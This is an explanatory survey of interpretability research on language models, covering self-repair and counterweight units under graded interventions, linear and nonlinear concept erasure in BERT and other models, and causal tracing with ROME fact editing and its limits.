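Suppose own = 1 and slope = −3. The unit contributes 1 − 3 = −2 in the intact model, +1 at the neutral dose and +4 at inversion. A researcher who compared the intact model with the neutral one would see the unit go from opposing the right verdict to supporting it, and would report 3 logits of repair, even though the same rule determines its contribution in all three cases.

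Units with a negative slope are counterweights. Those with a positive slope are reinforcing units, whose support shrinks as the core's signal weakens.

Real counterweights are usually less extreme than this one. The strongest in Qwen has an own term of about −1.8 and a slope of about −1.2, so its contribution goes from −3.0 in the intact model to −0.6 at inversion. It never supports the right verdict in this range, but its weaker opposition would still count as repair in a deletion study.

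The contribution of one Gemma neuron, which promotes the word "wrong", does change sign on true statements, rising from −1.42 in the intact model to +0.47 at inversion. Replacing the neuron's activation at inversion removes 31% of the remaining margin, whereas the same test on Llama's strongest counterweight removes only 1.7%. Llama's counterweights are tiny, with slopes no steeper than −0.03 in a model whose average margin is 3.9.

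### How well the law holds

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units that come after the core. They had chosen these units from the weights alone, because each directly raises or lowers the scores of words related to truth or falsehood. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were reinforcing units. Ahmad and colleagues describe the 68 as following the law, but the test doesn't check whether the response is a straight line, so a unit with a curved response also passes if its overall slope is clear enough.

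To check the shape of the responses, they fitted lines to the results at doses +1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the results at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% of the variance in Mistral and 80% to 91% in the other models. Joining the two nearest measured points cut the error score to about a quarter of that for the fitted lines, and a curve through all three points cut it to about a sixth. The responses therefore bend slightly, but they are still much smoother than one would expect from units that do nothing until most of the signal has gone. Beyond a dose of −1 the responses level off, and only ten of the 68 units continue to follow their fitted lines.

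The same units also respond in the models' original versions, before instruction tuning, so that tuning did not create the effect.

Normalization explains little of the change in contribution. In three example units, it accounted for at most 4.5% of the change, and at most 0.6% between doses +1 and −1. It only rescales contributions, so it can't turn an opposing contribution into a supporting one. This result doesn't carry over to deletions, because a swap, unlike a deletion, need not shrink the residual stream.

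The weights partly predict the size of the slope. Ahmad and colleagues compared the core's write direction with each unit's read directions, and closer matches tended to go with steeper slopes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). The comparison can't predict whether a unit is a counterweight or a reinforcing unit. It also predicts the size of a unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope, so it doesn't show that the weights encode the slope specifically.

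These results come from one task and one answer position. They also cover only units with a readable vocabulary, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other units.

### Why ordinary ablations give different doses

Any value that an experimenter gives the core corresponds to some dose. But zero, mean and resample ablation choose the value without regard to the pair, so the dose differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose a core neuron has activations of 6 and 2 on one pair, 5 and 4 on another, and an average of 4 over all statements. The true statements then receive these doses:

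| Replacement value | Pair with activations 6 and 2 | Pair with activations 5 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 | −9 |
| Mean (4) | 0 | −1 |
| 6, from another statement | +1 | +3 |
| 2, from another statement | −1 | −5 |

The doses are more extreme for the second pair because its two activations are close together, so the same change in value is larger relative to the gap between them. Zero ablation does much more here than remove the signal. On the first pair's true statement, it pushes the activation past the false statement's value, and on the false statement it gives a dose of +2, which doubles the signal.

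In the experiments, mean ablation produced doses as extreme as 5.1. Ahmad and colleagues also calculated doses for two of the name-movers in GPT-2 small. The dose from mean ablation fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 8% of pairs for head 9.9 and 40% for head 9.6. The law doesn't hold outside this range, so it can't give the exact effect of many of the deletions it is meant to explain.

A fixed replacement value always gives the two statements in a pair opposite doses, such as −2 and +2, which average zero. If the response is linear, a deletion therefore leaves a unit with only its own term on average, which can expose a counterweight's opposition without reversing the core's signal. The unit in the worked example would go from −2 to +1, but no fixed value could bring its average to +4.

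Differences in dose might explain why self-repair varied so much between tokens in Rushing and Nanda's data. But Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to averages over hundreds of pairs, so they have not shown that dose predicts repair on a single prompt. Dose is also harder to measure in ordinary text, because a token rarely has just one opposite. With more than two alternatives, the same replacement can be a different dose for each later unit.

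### Heads that seem dormant

The backup name-movers in GPT-2 small are harder for this account to explain. When Gong and colleagues deleted the name-movers but kept normalization fixed, the backups' effect still grew by about 80% of the usual amount.

Ahmad and colleagues also ran their dose experiment on this circuit, using pairs of sentences with the two names swapped and treating heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven later heads followed the law, and all were counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had a slope of −0.89. Five of the other six were backups, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. The count of seven depends on the choice of reference values. With those used for the true and false statements, all ten testable heads had reliable slopes, though the lines predicted new doses less well.

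The backups together already supported the right name in the intact model, and would have supported it more if the name-movers had written less. A negative slope therefore doesn't mean that a head opposes the right name. If the backups were opposing anything, it was the name-movers' signal.

A straight line is compatible even with a completely dormant backup. In Gong and colleagues' toy model, the output is q + (1 − q) × b, so a backup with b = 1 contributes 1 − q. It contributes 0 in the intact model (q = 1) and 1 after the deletion (q = 0). This is the law with own = 1 and slope = −1.

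One neuron in Mistral comes close to this. Its own term is 0.095 and its slope is −0.093, so its line gives a contribution of 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 at the neutral dose. "Dormant backup" and "counterweight" are equally accurate descriptions of this neuron.

Gupta and colleagues tried to separate the effect of weaker suppression from that of idle components becoming active in GPT-2 XL. The heads they identified as suppressing the right name subtracted only 0.41 logits in the intact model, which limits how much these heads could restore by suppressing less. When the researchers deleted twenty or more of the heads that retrieve the name, the remaining heads and MLPs restored at least twice as much as the suppressing heads did. But these components may include other kinds of counterweights, so the result doesn't show how much of the repair came from idle components.

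In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues also removed the retrieval heads' output from the input to selected later heads, while leaving it available to all other components. The suppressing heads again suppressed less. The backup heads, which had contributed more after an ordinary deletion, hardly changed, so they seem to respond to the loss through other components rather than by reading the missing signal directly.

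Indirect responses like this can make a dose curve hard to interpret. In GPT-2 small, the contribution of head 11.10 fell and then rose as the dose decreased. When Ahmad and colleagues also controlled head 10.7, which lies between the core and head 11.10, the curve became nearly straight. A bend in the curve therefore doesn't prove that a component switches on.

### What would separate the two accounts

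The dose scale misses responses to anything that the two versions of a prompt share. At any dose between +1 and −1, the name-movers still write one of the two names or a mixture of both, whereas deleting them removes both. A head that copies a name only when no earlier head has done so could have a slope near zero on the scale and still take over after a deletion. Rushing and Nanda's iterative inference hypothesis predicts heads like this. Two backup heads, 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes indistinguishable from zero, so they may be examples.

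A better test would scale the name-movers' whole output up and down in small steps and record what each backup contributes. The table compares a unit that responds in proportion with one that switches on only when less than half the signal is left.

| Strength of the name-movers' output | Proportional unit | Switching unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 1 (intact) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
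| 0 (deleted) | 3 | 3 |

The units are identical in the intact model and after a full deletion, but they differ for small changes. Ahmad and colleagues measured nothing between +½ and +1 or above +1.

The test would also have to look at individual prompts, because a unit that switches on at a different point on each prompt can still have a smooth average response. Gong and colleagues found that the backups contributed more as they removed more name-movers, but an average like theirs fits both accounts. The experimenter would then need to run the test twice, first holding the other heads between the name-movers and the backup at their original outputs, then letting those heads change, since some backups seem to respond to changes in the name-movers only through them.

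Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component would contradict their account if it had almost no slope in the intact model and became active only after a deletion. Their experiments do not rule out such components.

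## Erasing part-of-speech information from activations

Unlike an attention head or a neuron, a property such as a word's part of speech has no fixed place in the network where an experimenter could delete it, and many components may write it into the residual stream. Concept erasure therefore changes the activations so that a given class of classifiers can no longer predict the property, whichever components wrote it. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, unlike methods that remove a concept by editing them.

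### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to find out which grammatical properties BERT relies on when it predicts words. BERT has 12 layers and 768-dimensional activations, and each of its tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. The method of erasure, iterative nullspace projection, has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
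2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, which consists of the vectors that its weights turn into zeros. The classifier now gives every activation the same scores.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains and repeat, until a new classifier does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the commonest label.

Each round removes one direction per label. Fine part of speech, which includes distinctions such as singular versus plural nouns, has 45 labels, so its 13 rounds removed 585 directions. Losing 585 of 768 dimensions would harm BERT even if they had nothing to do with grammar, so Elazar and colleagues also tested removing the same number of random directions. The table shows how often BERT still predicted the right word after each kind of removal from the last layer's activations.

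| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The intact model scored about 94% because the word it had to predict was visible in the input. Erasing phrase boundaries from the last layer did not lower this score, although a probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing. No later layer could have restored the boundaries, because only the word-prediction step follows the last layer. BERT evidently had this information there but did not use it. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy had no clear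 relation to the damage from erasure.

When the word was masked, BERT predicted it with 57.0% accuracy. Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information lowered this to 6.0%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 24.7%. In the same setting, removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy by 73.7 points on conjunctions and 65.7 on determiners, but only 8.7 on nouns. In some sentences, the prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "a" to "final". The difference between word types makes sense because knowing that a word is a determiner leaves only a few candidates, while knowing it is a noun leaves thousands.

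### Whether later layers regain the information

Elazar and colleagues also erased coarse part of speech at one layer at a time, let the remaining layers run, and trained new probes on those layers' activations. With the word visible, later layers regained most of the information after an erasure in the first seven layers, and the new probes scored only 5.7 to 12.7 points below their usual accuracy. After erasures in the upper layers, they scored 16.6 to 46.4 points below it. One likely reason for the recovery is that the activations still contained the word's identity, which largely determines its part of speech. A later layer could therefore work out the part of speech again if enough layers remained.

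When the word was hidden, by contrast, probes on later layers reached only 32.7% to 42.1% accuracy after an erasure at the second layer, not far above the 31.8% from guessing. At a hidden word's position, the model has to infer the part of speech from the context, and the later layers apparently repeated little of that inference.

The effect on word prediction also depended on the layer. When the word was visible, erasing coarse part of speech did the most harm at layer 11, where it reduced performance by 41.0 points, even though probes could read part of speech well at every layer. When the word was hidden, erasure had the largest effects around layer 3 and at layer 12. The small effects of early erasures in the visible setting are poor evidence that BERT doesn't use part of speech, because later layers recovered it before BERT made its prediction.

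### When a linear classifier can only guess

Nullspace projection stops when newly trained classifiers fail, but this doesn't prove that every linear classifier would fail. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. For part of speech, this means that nouns, verbs and every other tag must have the same average activation.

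A linear classifier turns an activation x into scores b + Cx. The proof measures its errors with a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy that researchers normally use to train classifiers. For a convex loss, the average loss over several scores is never below the loss at their average. Within class i, therefore,

average loss ≥ loss at the scores b + Cμᵢ

where μᵢ is the mean activation of class i. If every class has the same mean μ, the right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that gives the scores b + Cμ to every input. That classifier ignores its input, so it can do no better than the best constant guess, and neither can the original one.

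For the other direction, start from the best constant guess under cross-entropy, which gives each class i a probability equal to its frequency pᵢ. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights for class i is

pᵢ × (μ − μᵢ)

where μ is now the mean of all activations. If any class mean differs from μ, this slope is not zero. A small change in the weights then lowers the loss, so some linear classifier beats guessing.

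The result is about loss, not accuracy. Suppose an activation is a single number that equals 1 in 90% of class A cases and −9 in the rest, with the signs reversed for class B. Both classes have mean 0, yet the rule "positive means A" is right 90% of the time. Training with a convex loss will not find this rule, because the rare large errors raise the loss more than the frequent correct predictions lower it.

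### The LEACE formula

Many transformations make the class means equal. Belrose and colleagues derived the one that changes the activations least, in average squared distance, among all those that multiply by a matrix and add a constant:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

It works as follows:

1. Subtract the overall mean μ from the activation.
2. Multiply by W, the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix. This "whitening" makes the dimensions uncorrelated and gives them equal variance.
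3. Apply P, which keeps only the directions in which the whitened class means differ. With k classes there are at most k − 1 of them.
4. Multiply by W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, which undoes the whitening.
5. Subtract the result from the original activation.

For each class mean μᵢ, the whitened difference between μᵢ and μ lies entirely in the directions that P keeps. Steps 1 to 4 therefore return exactly μᵢ − μ. Subtracting this from μᵢ gives μ, so all the class means end up equal.

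Whitening matters when dimensions are correlated. Suppose an activation is (c + n, n), where c is 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, and n is 1 or −1 with equal probability for both classes. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so an ordinary projection sets the first number to zero and leaves (0, n). LEACE uses the correlation between the two numbers to separate c from n, subtracts only c, and leaves (n, n). The average squared change is 1 with LEACE and 2 with the ordinary projection.

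LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's activations to erase 18 part-of-speech tags. Nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by guessing. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at one layer at a time, LEACE had little effect on word prediction before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. Nullspace projection had its largest effect at layer 6, so the choice of method can change which layer seems to matter.

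### The BERT experiment with other methods

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats part of the original experiment with the two methods already described and a third, mean projection. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the mean of all the other classes to the mean of that class. The table shows the results for fine-grained part of speech at the last layer, with the word visible.

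| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

The original result for nullspace projection did not replicate. The method needed 17 rounds instead of 13, and removing 765 random directions did more damage than removing the grammatical ones. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to random factors in how the classifiers are trained. The two gentler methods support the original conclusion that BERT uses part of speech, but they suggest a much smaller effect. Accuracy fell by 23 points with LEACE, compared with 82 in the original experiment, so most of the original fall probably came from losing other information.

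Removing the same number of random directions is an imperfect control because it changes the activations less than LEACE does. With the word hidden, the cosine similarity between the original and changed activations was 0.97 for random removal and 0.86 for LEACE. Some of LEACE's extra damage could therefore come from the size of the change.

Another control gives the erased labels back to the model as additional inputs and trains a new word-prediction step. Accuracy reached 96.8% after mean projection or LEACE and 92.2% after nullspace projection, which is consistent with nullspace projection destroying more unrelated information. But this control inflates accuracy for every method. Elazar and colleagues found that the added labels and training raised accuracy by three to four points even without any erasure.

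### Four points that defeat linear erasure

Classes with equal means can still be easy to tell apart. For example, each of the four points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) can be labelled with the product of its coordinates. The points labelled 1 are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with mean (0, 0). The points labelled −1 are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also with mean (0, 0). LEACE therefore changes nothing, and no linear classifier can beat guessing, even though the coordinates determine the label.

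Two neurons are enough to recover it:

max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

This sum is 2 when the label is 1 and 0 when the label is −1. An MLP in the next layer could compute it and write it along a single direction, where a linear classifier could read it. Later layers can therefore recover a linearly erased property without information from other positions. This limit matters most in the middle of a network, where more MLPs follow.

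LEACE makes the class means equal for the mixture of texts used to compute them, but the means may still differ within one kind of text or in new data. Suppose the first coordinate of the same points is 1 for news and −1 for fiction. Among the news examples, the label equals the second coordinate, so a linear classifier trained only on news would be right every time. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' experiment, a new linear probe identified fine part of speech with 16.3% accuracy after LEACE, slightly above the 13.2% from always choosing the most common tag.

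Making the averages equal also leaves individual activations far apart. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, used LEACE to erase negation from single layers of BERT. This reduced the distance between closely matched inputs that differed in negation by only about 3% at layer 3 and 10% at layer 11, while random erasure had almost no effect.

### Information at other positions

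An erasure at one layer removes information only from the activations that the experimenter edits. Elazar and colleagues left BERT's special tokens, such as those that mark the start and end of the input, unchanged because they had fitted the projection without those tokens. The special tokens might have helped restore part of speech by passing information about it to other tokens in later layers, but nobody tested whether they did.

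*Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) gives clearer evidence that a property can spread to other positions. In BERT, information about the subject's number (singular or plural) starts at the subject's position and ends at the verb's position, where it determines the verb's form. In the middle layers it spreads across several positions, especially when the sentence contains another cue, such as a second verb that agrees with the subject. Erasing it only at the subject's position in a middle layer would leave copies at other positions that attention could still use.

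Part-of-speech information can remain even after erasure at every position. The eraser removes only what each activation reveals about its own token's part of speech. The activation at "the" may still indicate that a noun is likely to follow, and attention can carry this to the next position. The guarantee also applies to each activation separately, so two activations may together determine something that neither reveals alone.

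### Concept scrubbing

Belrose and colleagues proposed concept scrubbing to stop the information from returning. They fit LEACE to the activations at the first layer, erase the concept there, and run the changed activations through that layer. They then fit a new eraser to the result and repeat the process through the last layer. Fitting all the erasers on the intact model would not be enough, because each erasure changes the class means of the activations that later layers receive. According to Belrose and colleagues, nullspace projection is too destructive for this procedure because applying it at several layers reduces a model's output to gibberish.

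They scrubbed part of speech from seven language models and measured the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column of the table gives the loss from predicting tokens by their overall frequency alone.

| Model | Intact | Random erasure | Part of speech scrubbed | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
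| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing part of speech at least doubled the loss in every model, whereas erasing random directions at every layer did almost no harm to most of them. Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. But some of the damage must have another cause, because three of the four Pythia models ended up worse than predictions from token frequency alone, which a model that had lost only grammatical information could still have used. Scrubbing probably also produced activations that later layers could not handle.

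The damage also depends on the eraser. An earlier method called SAL gives the same linear guarantee but doesn't adjust for correlations between dimensions. Scrubbing LLaMA 7B with SAL raised the loss to 3.24 instead of 1.73, so using SAL alone would have greatly exaggerated the importance of part of speech.

Scrubbing every layer may not remove all the information either. Belrose and colleagues applied the eraser to each block's input just after normalization. In LLaMA and Pythia, that input is a normalized copy of the residual stream, so erasing information from the copy would leave it in the stream. The blocks could no longer extract the information linearly, but the residual connections could still carry it past them towards the output.

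In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) used scrubbing on a small model with three encoder and three decoder layers, trained to translate English into Japanese or into logical formulas. The test sentences combined familiar words in unfamiliar structures. Kumon and Yanaka found a subnetwork, a subset of the model's weights, that handled one such structure with over 90% accuracy. Scrubbing either phrase boundaries or grammatical relations reduced its accuracy to almost zero, except when they scrubbed grammatical relations from the translation model. They take this exception as a sign that the subnetwork partly relies on a method that does not use syntax. The subnetwork could also have used grammatical relations in a nonlinear form, which scrubbing does not remove.

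### Erasing nonlinear information

To keep nonlinear classifiers from recovering the class as well, an eraser has to make the whole distribution of activations the same for every class. In the four-point example, deleting the second coordinate does this, because both classes then contain 1 and −1 equally often. It also removes all other information in that coordinate.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, search for projections of this kind. Their method, LEOPARD, trains a projection to minimize a measure of how much the class distributions differ, which is zero only if the distributions coincide. In practice, this training does not make the means exactly equal, so the best version first applies a form of LEACE and then trains the projection on what remains. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep.

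In one test, they used LEOPARD to erase gender from BERT's activations for short biographies. Before erasure, a nonlinear classifier identified gender with 99.4% accuracy. When LEOPARD kept 150 dimensions, this fell to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% expected from guessing, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. When it kept only 50 dimensions, gender and profession accuracy were both 54.1%. Belrose and colleagues had used LEACE on a version of the same dataset, and profession accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Protecting against nonlinear classifiers therefore reduced profession accuracy much more, perhaps partly because gender and profession are correlated in the data.

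The classifiers tested on LEOPARD could recover very little part-of-speech information, but another classifier might recover more. Belrose and colleagues suspect that, without detailed knowledge of the process that generated the data, no practical method can stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering a concept while preserving the rest of the activation. In the worst case, an activation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

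*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) criticizes earlier nonlinear methods for their limited guarantees. In its method, an encoder learns a representation that is independent of the concept, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from this representation and a chosen value of the concept. If the representation is independent, no classifier can recover the concept from it. Giving the decoder a different value can change the concept instead of erasing it. The guarantee depends on independence and accurate reconstruction, which training may achieve only approximately.

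### Single units and shared directions

Removing a direction from the activations can reveal a dependence that deleting individual neurons misses. If unit i has activation aᵢ and writes along the vector wᵢ, the total that a layer's units write along a direction v is

a₁(w₁·v) + a₂(w₂·v) + a₃(w₃·v) + …

Deleting a unit removes only that unit's contribution along the direction v, whereas projecting out v removes the contributions of all units. If fifty units each contribute 0.2, deleting one reduces the total from 10 to 9.8, while projecting out v reduces it to 0.

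*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) compared the two interventions in a 12-layer language model with 125 million parameters. Some units in the model's MLPs compute simple logical combinations, such as "A and not B", which makes them easier to interpret. One unit in the first layer separates frequent function words and punctuation from content words. Ablating this unit changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so the unit seemed unimportant.

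Oskin then removed the direction for this distinction from the first MLP's output. This raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction, and the damage was greatest at function words. Removing a direction that marks sentence boundaries raised the loss 228 times as much as removing a random one. Oskin concludes that many units carry each feature, so no single unit is necessary.

Removing these directions does far more damage than removing random ones, but the ratios do not measure the absolute damage, which could be small if removing a random direction does almost none. The model's MLPs are also unusual, so the degree of redundancy may differ in standard transformers.

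## Restoring and editing a stored fact

Most of the experiments so far removed something from a working model. Causal tracing instead damages the input, then restores single activations to see which of them bring the answer back. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where GPT-2 XL stores facts, and then built an editing method on the result.

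### Three runs of the same prompt

The experimenters used 1,000 factual prompts that the model completed correctly, and ran each one in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the experimenters save every activation. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0%.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens ("The Space Needle"). The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves. The average probability fell to 8.5%.
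3. In the restored run, they add the noise again, but at one token and one layer they put back the vector from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The indirect effect of an activation is the probability it brings back:

indirect effect = P(answer in restored run) − P(answer in corrupted run)

Restoring the last position's vector after the last layer must recover the full 18.5 points, because the model computes its output from that vector. The new finding was that recovery also peaked much earlier, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring only that token's vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the loss.

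Meng and colleagues then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs at that token, ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single output generally had a negligible effect. Restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. The peak therefore comes from a group of layers, and its position varied between prompts. For "Windows Media Player", for example, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name.

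Restoring a vector could help either because the vector already holds the fact or because later MLPs can look the fact up once they receive a clean input. To test which, the experimenters restored a vector while holding the MLP outputs at the same token at their corrupted values. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring vectors in higher layers helped almost as much as before. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not produce this difference between layers. This is good evidence that, in these runs, the middle MLPs turn a vector that identifies the subject into one that contains facts about it.

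### Enough is different from needed

Restoration tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring back the answer in a damaged run, not whether the intact model needs it. The two small functions from earlier sections show how much sufficiency and necessity can differ. Both inputs are 1 in the intact network and 0 after the damage.

| Output | Remove one input from the intact network | Restore one input in the damaged network |
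|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | Stays at 1 | Returns to 1 |
| min(a, b) | Falls to 0 | Stays at 0 |

When a model holds spare copies of a fact, causal tracing attributes the full effect to each copy, even though the answer would survive the loss of either. It attributes no effect to either of two inputs when the output needs both. A large indirect effect is also weak evidence of where a fact is stored, since restoring the final vector at the last position recovers the whole answer without showing that the model stores its facts there.

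*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves a similar result for patching between two ordinary prompts. If components add to a score, patching one changes the score by the difference between its contributions on the two prompts, whereas deleting it changes the score by its contribution on one prompt. Suppose two heads each write +3 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, and the model answers "yes" when the total is positive. The total is 6 on A and −2 on B. Patching one head's +3 into B raises the total to 2 and flips the answer. Deleting one head leaves 3 on A and −1 on B, so neither answer changes. Patching either head is therefore sufficient to flip the answer on B even though neither head is necessary for the original answers, and this happens without any other component reacting to the change.

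Choe and colleagues ran both kinds of test, and both pointed to early attention in most of the Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on Qwen. The restoration test showed no clear contribution from early attention in the LLaMA models or in a DeepSeek model built on LLaMA, so the pattern seems to come from the base model.

Their other test zeroes the outputs of several layers. Unlike tracing, it starts from an undamaged prompt, so it tests whether the model needs those layers to gather information about the subject. Together, the two tests are stronger evidence for the role of early attention in Qwen than either is alone.

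Choe and colleagues suggest that editing methods for Qwen-based models should therefore target attention more than MLPs. That advice assumes the best place to change a fact is where tracing finds it.

### Rewriting a fact in one layer

Meng and colleagues made the same assumption when they designed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). An MLP first turns its input into a hidden activation k, then multiplies k by a matrix W to produce its output. They treat W as a memory that returns a stored value Wk for each key k. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

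1. Find the subject's key k\* by averaging the hidden activation at the last subject token over 50 short random texts that end with the subject.
2. Search for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" and hardly changes how it continues "The Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that the key k\* returns v\*:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Multiplying both sides by k\* gives W′k\* = v\*. The matrix C records how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia, and including it keeps the outputs for other keys close to their original values.

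On 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was paraphrased. For similar subjects, whose answers should not change, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Edits worked best at the last subject token and carried over best to paraphrases at layer 18, near the tracing peak. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the middle MLPs store the facts.

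The formula subtracts whatever the layer used to return for k\*, so the layer will return v\* whether it previously held the fact or nothing relevant. A successful edit therefore shows that the layer's output can influence the answer, but not that the fact was stored there.

### Tracing does not predict where edits work

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether the tracing result for an individual fact predicts which layer is best for editing it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one through the MLPs in windows of five layers, and edited each one at nine different layers. Their main measure of success was

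rewrite score = (new answer's probability after − before) / (1 − probability before)

A score of 1, or 100%, means the model became certain of the new answer. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method, MEMIT, normally edit. Yet ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

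Scores so close to the maximum leave little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing tasks and three other methods: MEMIT, which spreads an edit over five layers, and constrained fine-tuning of one layer or five. The table shows the share of variance explained when they fine-tuned five layers, the same number they restored in tracing.

| Goal of the edit | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
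|---|---|---|
| Give a new, false answer | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Give the answer that the model gave with a noised subject | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Make the true answer less likely | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Make the true answer more likely | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Give the true answer despite a noised subject | 63.4% | 66.6% |

Across all 20 combinations of task and method, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and adding the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. The clearest positive relation appeared in the last task, which Hase and colleagues designed to resemble tracing, with the same noise and the same aim of restoring the true answer. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

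Tracing was no better at predicting edit success for the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers, where it raised the explained variance for ROME from 92.7% to 92.9%. Its failure therefore doesn't seem to come from facts being spread so widely that any edited layer holds part of them. Locating facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them also failed to predict edit success.

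Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have contributed. This is plausible because a transformer's layers all add to the same residual stream. Many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to store it.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit to a model's activations at a given location. In one of their examples, the best edits at randomly chosen locations changed the model's behaviour as effectively as training the whole model did. They concluded that a successful edit is little or no evidence that its location encodes the behaviour. Some editing work now skips tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, which tests edits to moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, applies ROME at the layer a software package sets by default.

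### Patching through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, propose a mechanism that would let an edit succeed in a layer that does not store the fact. Their argument starts from subspace patching, which replaces an activation's component along one direction and leaves the rest alone. If h is the original activation, h′ the activation on another input and v a unit vector, then

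patched activation = h + ((h′ − h)·v) v

A simple network can turn an input x into three hidden numbers, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and compute its output as 2h₂ + h₃. The output equals x, and it comes entirely from h₃. The number h₁ varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The number h₂ could affect the output, but it is dormant because it is always zero.

Suppose we now patch from input 5 into input 1 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has no h₃ component. The activations, (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), differ by (4, 0, 4), and the component of this difference along v is (2, 2, 0). The patched activation is therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output the network gives for input 5, although h₃ still has its old value. The patch activates h₂ using the difference in h₁, which normally has no effect on the output.

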